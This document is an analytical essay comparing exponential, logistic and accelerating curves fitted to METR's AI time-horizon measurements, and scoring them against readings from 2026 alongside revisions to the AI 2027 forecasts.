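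Kwa and colleagues extended the exponential trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their 80 percent interval for reaching that horizon ran from late 2028 to early 2031. But they noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. The trend across the six models from 2024 and 2025 implies a doubling time of about four months and puts half the probability in 2027 and early 2028.

The choice between these two rates matters far more than the accuracy of any one horizon. Starting from o1's 39 minutes, Kwa and colleagues calculated that doubling the doubling time would delay the one-month horizon by 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon would delay it by only 0.6 years. The growth rate is also better measured than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed doubling times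 by less than 10 percent, although a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong too.

### An S-curve with its inflection in the past

In a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They estimated that the curve's inflection, the date when an S-curve gains the most minutes per month, was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. METR had also tried an S-curve in 2025, but put the inflection far in the future.

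The S-curve was fitted to raw minutes, so the last few models had nearly all the weight in the fit. On a linear scale, those models lie close to a straight line, like the middle of an S. The S-curve's mean squared error of 27 is not directly comparable with the 340 for METR's exponential.

Ge and colleagues also had a theory of why growth might level off. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on its basic ability and on its skill at reasoning:

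horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning arrived and kept total growth going, and reasoning would soon level off too.

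The fit does little to support that account. The mean squared error was 204 with S-shaped components and 2,875 with exponential ones. But the exponential version becomes a single exponential when γ₂ is zero, so its best fit to the horizons could not have had a higher error than METR's 340. Its error is so high because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks but scored it on horizons. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the curve's shape with that of the fitting method.

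They also proved a theorem about products of S-curves with evenly spaced inflections. Such a product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and plateaus when the last one does. This shows how a plateau could follow years of apparently exponential growth. But the growth rate of this simplified product never rises, so the theorem cannot explain the speed-up of 2024. The fitted model can produce a speed-up because its reasoning term starts from nothing.

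Ge and colleagues call continuing exponential growth "a plausible viewpoint", say they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are, and acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They think whether progress stalls depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives, and the time horizons contain no information about that. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer title, which states that capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

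### How the ceiling held up

The ceiling of a fitted logistic curve is easy to estimate because it is twice the curve's value at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread of comments on METR's results, lists horizons of 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes, so it must pass through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in early June. Its ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes.

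METR had already published a higher figure in December 2025, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. METR (2026) gives an interval for that measurement from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, which is too wide to rule out the ceiling. But METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the date on the preprint. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound is well above the ceiling.

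An early version of Claude Mythos Preview followed, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. According to the news site Tokenfeed, the interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The June 2025 inflection is also wrong, because the record time horizon grew faster in minutes after that date. It rose by 45 minutes between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and by about seven hours between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which were released two and a half months apart. An S-curve may still describe the whole history of AI, but with a later inflection.

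The seven-month exponential was also too low. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, that rate gives only about two and a half hours in February 2026, less than the S-curve's ceiling. The two-part model was too low as well, because its projections stay close to METR's until July 2026. The S-curve attracted the ridicule because it also predicted a plateau.

### How long should a trend last?

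METR says it rejected the logistic because growth in the horizon has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that small changes in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander lists other cases where forecasters expected a trend to flatten too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for solar installations. Alexander puts the S-curve of Ge and colleagues first. These examples show that the mistake is common, but Alexander picked them because the forecasts failed. The essay also describes airspeed records, which did level off, at about 3,500 km/h.

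Alexander recommends Lindy's law for someone who knows nothing about the process behind a trend. Under this law, the median time until a trend changes shape is the time since it last did. If a trend has kept its shape for T years, the chance that it changes within another x years is x/(T + x). Counting from 2019, the trend in AI progress has lasted seven years, so it has a 22 percent chance of changing within the next two.

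The answer depends on the starting date. Horizons began to grow faster in 2024, and by Alexander's wording, T should be counted from the last change of shape. With T = 2, the chance of another change within two years is 50 percent. The law doesn't indicate the direction of that change, which could as easily be a speed-up as a slowdown. It is a useful warning against announcing a plateau without a reason, but it can't be used to tell whether the growth rate is constant or rising.

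### Doublings that get shorter

The best-known forecast of faster-than-exponential growth is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the accelerating version of its timelines model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last.

Supporters of faster-than-exponential forecasts point to the shorter doubling times of 2024. They also argue that a system able to do a week of work may need few new skills to do a month of it (see the first section). Their boldest argument depends on how the horizon is defined. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that succeeds at least 50 percent of the time on every task human experts can complete would have an infinite 50 percent horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must reach infinity at a finite date, which no exponential does.

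That argument is valid but is of very little use to a forecaster. It gives no date, and it does not require the doubling times to shrink gradually beforehand, so the horizon could grow at a constant rate for a decade and then jump.

The acceleration might also come from how the time horizon is measured rather than from faster improvement in AI. If, beyond some task length, each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds less difficulty for AI, a steady improvement in ability would make the horizon grow ever faster. Nguyen and Fithian's fitted difficulty curve shows no sign of this, but very few of METR's tasks are long enough to test it.

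In a long critique published in June 2025, the pseudonymous physicist and blogger titotal argued that neither the theory nor the past data gave the accelerating curve much support, and that the curve reached infinity at nearly the same date whatever horizon it started from. The second point follows from adding up the doubling times. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4/0.1, or 40, months in total, regardless of the starting horizon.

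The assumed rate of shrinkage therefore determines the date. The table starts from a four-month doubling time in March 2025. It shows when each curve reaches infinity and how long the previous ten doublings should have taken.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for the previous ten doublings | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.3 years | never |
| 5% | 4.5 years | November 2031 |
| 10% | 6.2 years | July 2028 |
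| 15% | 9.1 years | mid-2027 |

The actual ten doublings took about six years, so 10 percent fits the history rather well. But a single break in 2024, from about nine months per doubling to four, gives the same six years and the same recent pace, and it never reaches infinity. Largely the same evidence therefore supports both the accelerating curve and the break.

### Corrections larger than the data

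The AI Futures Project replied to titotal, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected its model. The changes moved one of the model's median dates for a superhuman coder 27 months later, from August 2027 to November 2029, without any new measurement of AI.

Later revisions mixed measurement with judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo cut the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because METR's new tasks gave a faster trend. Over ten doublings, that brings the date forward by 15 months. Impressed by Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three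 years to one. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about another six months.

By August, the group regarded the dispute about the curve's shape as a serious weakness of the whole method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions. They were also unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough to automate coding. This is why they added the methods based on programmers' productivity and on revenue.

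Their latest argument for acceleration relies on an estimate by METR rather than on the horizon curve. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the increase. After this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

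This evidence concerns a mechanism, so it supports future acceleration more directly than a curve fitted to past horizons does. Kwa and colleagues had expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which has now happened. But the estimate covers only one company, and METR published it in heavily redacted form. It also implies a testable prediction that if Anthropic keeps up twice its old pace and the horizon responds in proportion, the doubling time for its models' horizons should fall to about half its former value.

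### Four trends that tie

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data showed early in 2026 that doubts about the shape are justified. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each task together, as examiners do with students and questions. METR's method treats all tasks that take humans the same time as equally hard, while the reanalysis lets their difficulty differ. It then models ability over time in four ways.

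| Trend in ability | Mean date of a one-month horizon | Mean date of a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never | |

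The four trends fit the existing results about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores differ by at most about 6 points, and they predict success on individual tasks with nearly the same accuracy. But their forecasts differ widely for a time horizon of 125 years, which some forecasters treat as enough to automate coding. The linear and quadratic trends reach it two years and seven months apart, and the saturating trend almost never reaches it.

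Most of that gap arises after the one-month mark. Going from one month to 125 years requires 10.6 doublings. These take nearly four years at the linear trend's rate of 4.3 months each, but only about two years on the quadratic trend.

The reanalysis also fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed beforehand, so any such date based on these data reflects the forecaster's prior. The horizons contain almost no information about when, or whether, a singularity in the trend will occur.

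The reanalysis did not fit a line with a break, although the series has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when older models are included. Its main version leaves out most of the earlier period. It therefore shows that recent data cannot distinguish a steady growth rate from a rising or falling one, but it does not show how well a line with a break would fit by comparison.

Its claim about reliability is more doubtful. It puts the horizon at 80 percent success about ten times lower than METR does, because a random task of a given length may be much harder than a typical one. Statisticians who work with METR replied that METR's simpler curve already reflects much of this variation in difficulty, and one had built a similar model that gave 80 percent horizons twice as high as METR's. They probably disagree because many of the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks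 are guesses. One of the statisticians recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both a guess and a real measurement, only 60 percent of the guesses were within a factor of three. Treating those errors as real differences in difficulty would lower the 80 percent horizon. The effect on the growth rate is small either way.

### Scoring the curves against 2026

We can compare the curves using METR's readings from 2026. The table gives 50 percent horizons in hours. All the curves except the S-curve start from 50 minutes in February 2025.

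| Curve | February 2026 | April 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | at most 3.3 | at most 3.3 | at most 3.3 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.0 | 8.5 | 31 |
| Doubling in 4 months, then 10% less each time | 7.5 | 12 | 105 |
| METR's reading | 12 (5.3 to 66) | 16 or more (8.5 to 55) | about 40 |

The April reading is for the early Mythos Preview and is dated by the model's launch. The November figure comes from an update by Kinniment and colleagues, which used a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

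By November, the S-curve and the seven-month exponential were both too low by a factor of six or more, so the readings rule them out. No plausible error in the human times would make the S-curve fit, because an error that affected every horizon equally would change the curve's ceiling by the same factor.

The choice between the last two curves is much less clear. The accelerating curve is closer in the spring, and the four-month exponential in November. The accelerating curve's error in November also depends on its starting rate. If its first doubling takes five months instead of four, it gives 29 hours, almost the same as the exponential's 31. A year later, that accelerating curve would be at about 940 hours and the exponential at about 250.

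The latest growth rate also shows no acceleration since 2024. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, the same as the 109 days METR estimated from its old tasks for the period since 2024, although the new tasks make a close comparison risky.

The accelerating curve published in *AI 2027* was less accurate than the version in the table. A commenter in tdo's thread read the published curve's 80 percent horizon at the end of 2025 as four hours, and thought GPT-5's 25 minutes was already strong evidence against it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of the year was about 42 minutes, so the four-hour figure was nearly six times too high.

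Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 fell between the extremes. In January, Cotra put the horizon implied by the long-run trend at somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the median to 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. The 80th percentile was 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median within weeks, and the November figure is at about the 80th percentile. Averaging the two rates gave a better forecast than the old trend alone, but still gave the old trend too much weight.

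### Too few tasks above sixteen hours

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the tasks it used until the autumn. According to Tokenfeed, only five of those 228 tasks are longer than 16 hours. If a system has an even chance of completing each of the five, the standard error of its success rate is 22 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were about a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons. If success rates fall with task length at that pace, an error of 22 points changes the horizon by a factor of nearly three, equivalent to about six months of progress at the recent rate.

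Shorter tasks add some information, but only through the assumed shape of the success curve. Once a system completes nearly all the short tasks, its estimated horizon depends on how METR extends that curve to lengths where it has few tasks, so small technical choices can change the estimate. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March, recent horizons fell by up to 20 percent, while older ones changed less.

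The shortage of long tasks makes some forecasts harder to test than others. METR had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than three hours, so an S-curve with a three-hour ceiling was easy to refute, but a ceiling of 100 hours would be very hard to confirm or refute. A few long tasks with faulty scoring, which no system could pass, might make progress appear to plateau.

Some of the most informative models also have no usable reading. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, not the one Anthropic launched in April. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* uses Anthropic's version of the ECI to predict 40.3 hours for the launch version, beyond what the old tasks could measure. If that prediction is right, the April reading in the table understates the frontier by more than half, and the accelerating curve looks better. METR's page also listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5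 as untested, and METR says readers should not treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

The November tasks extend the range, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates. This matters for the choice of curve because the two remaining curves differ mainly at long horizons. If the estimates for month-long projects are four times too high, a constant growth rate could look like acceleration for a year or more.

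The new tasks also include a few that call for judgment and cannot be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. There are not yet enough tasks of this kind to fit any of the three curves to progress on them.

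Data from inside AI companies point to slower growth on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on staff members' real tasks at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's trend. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may arise because METR's horizons mostly reflect contractors' times. On a handful of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

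Naam finds that the gap roughly tripled between June and the autumn, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. A difference in whose time counts would explain the gap's size but not its growth. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a long-run rate, but they give a reason to doubt that the four-month doubling applies outside tasks like METR's.
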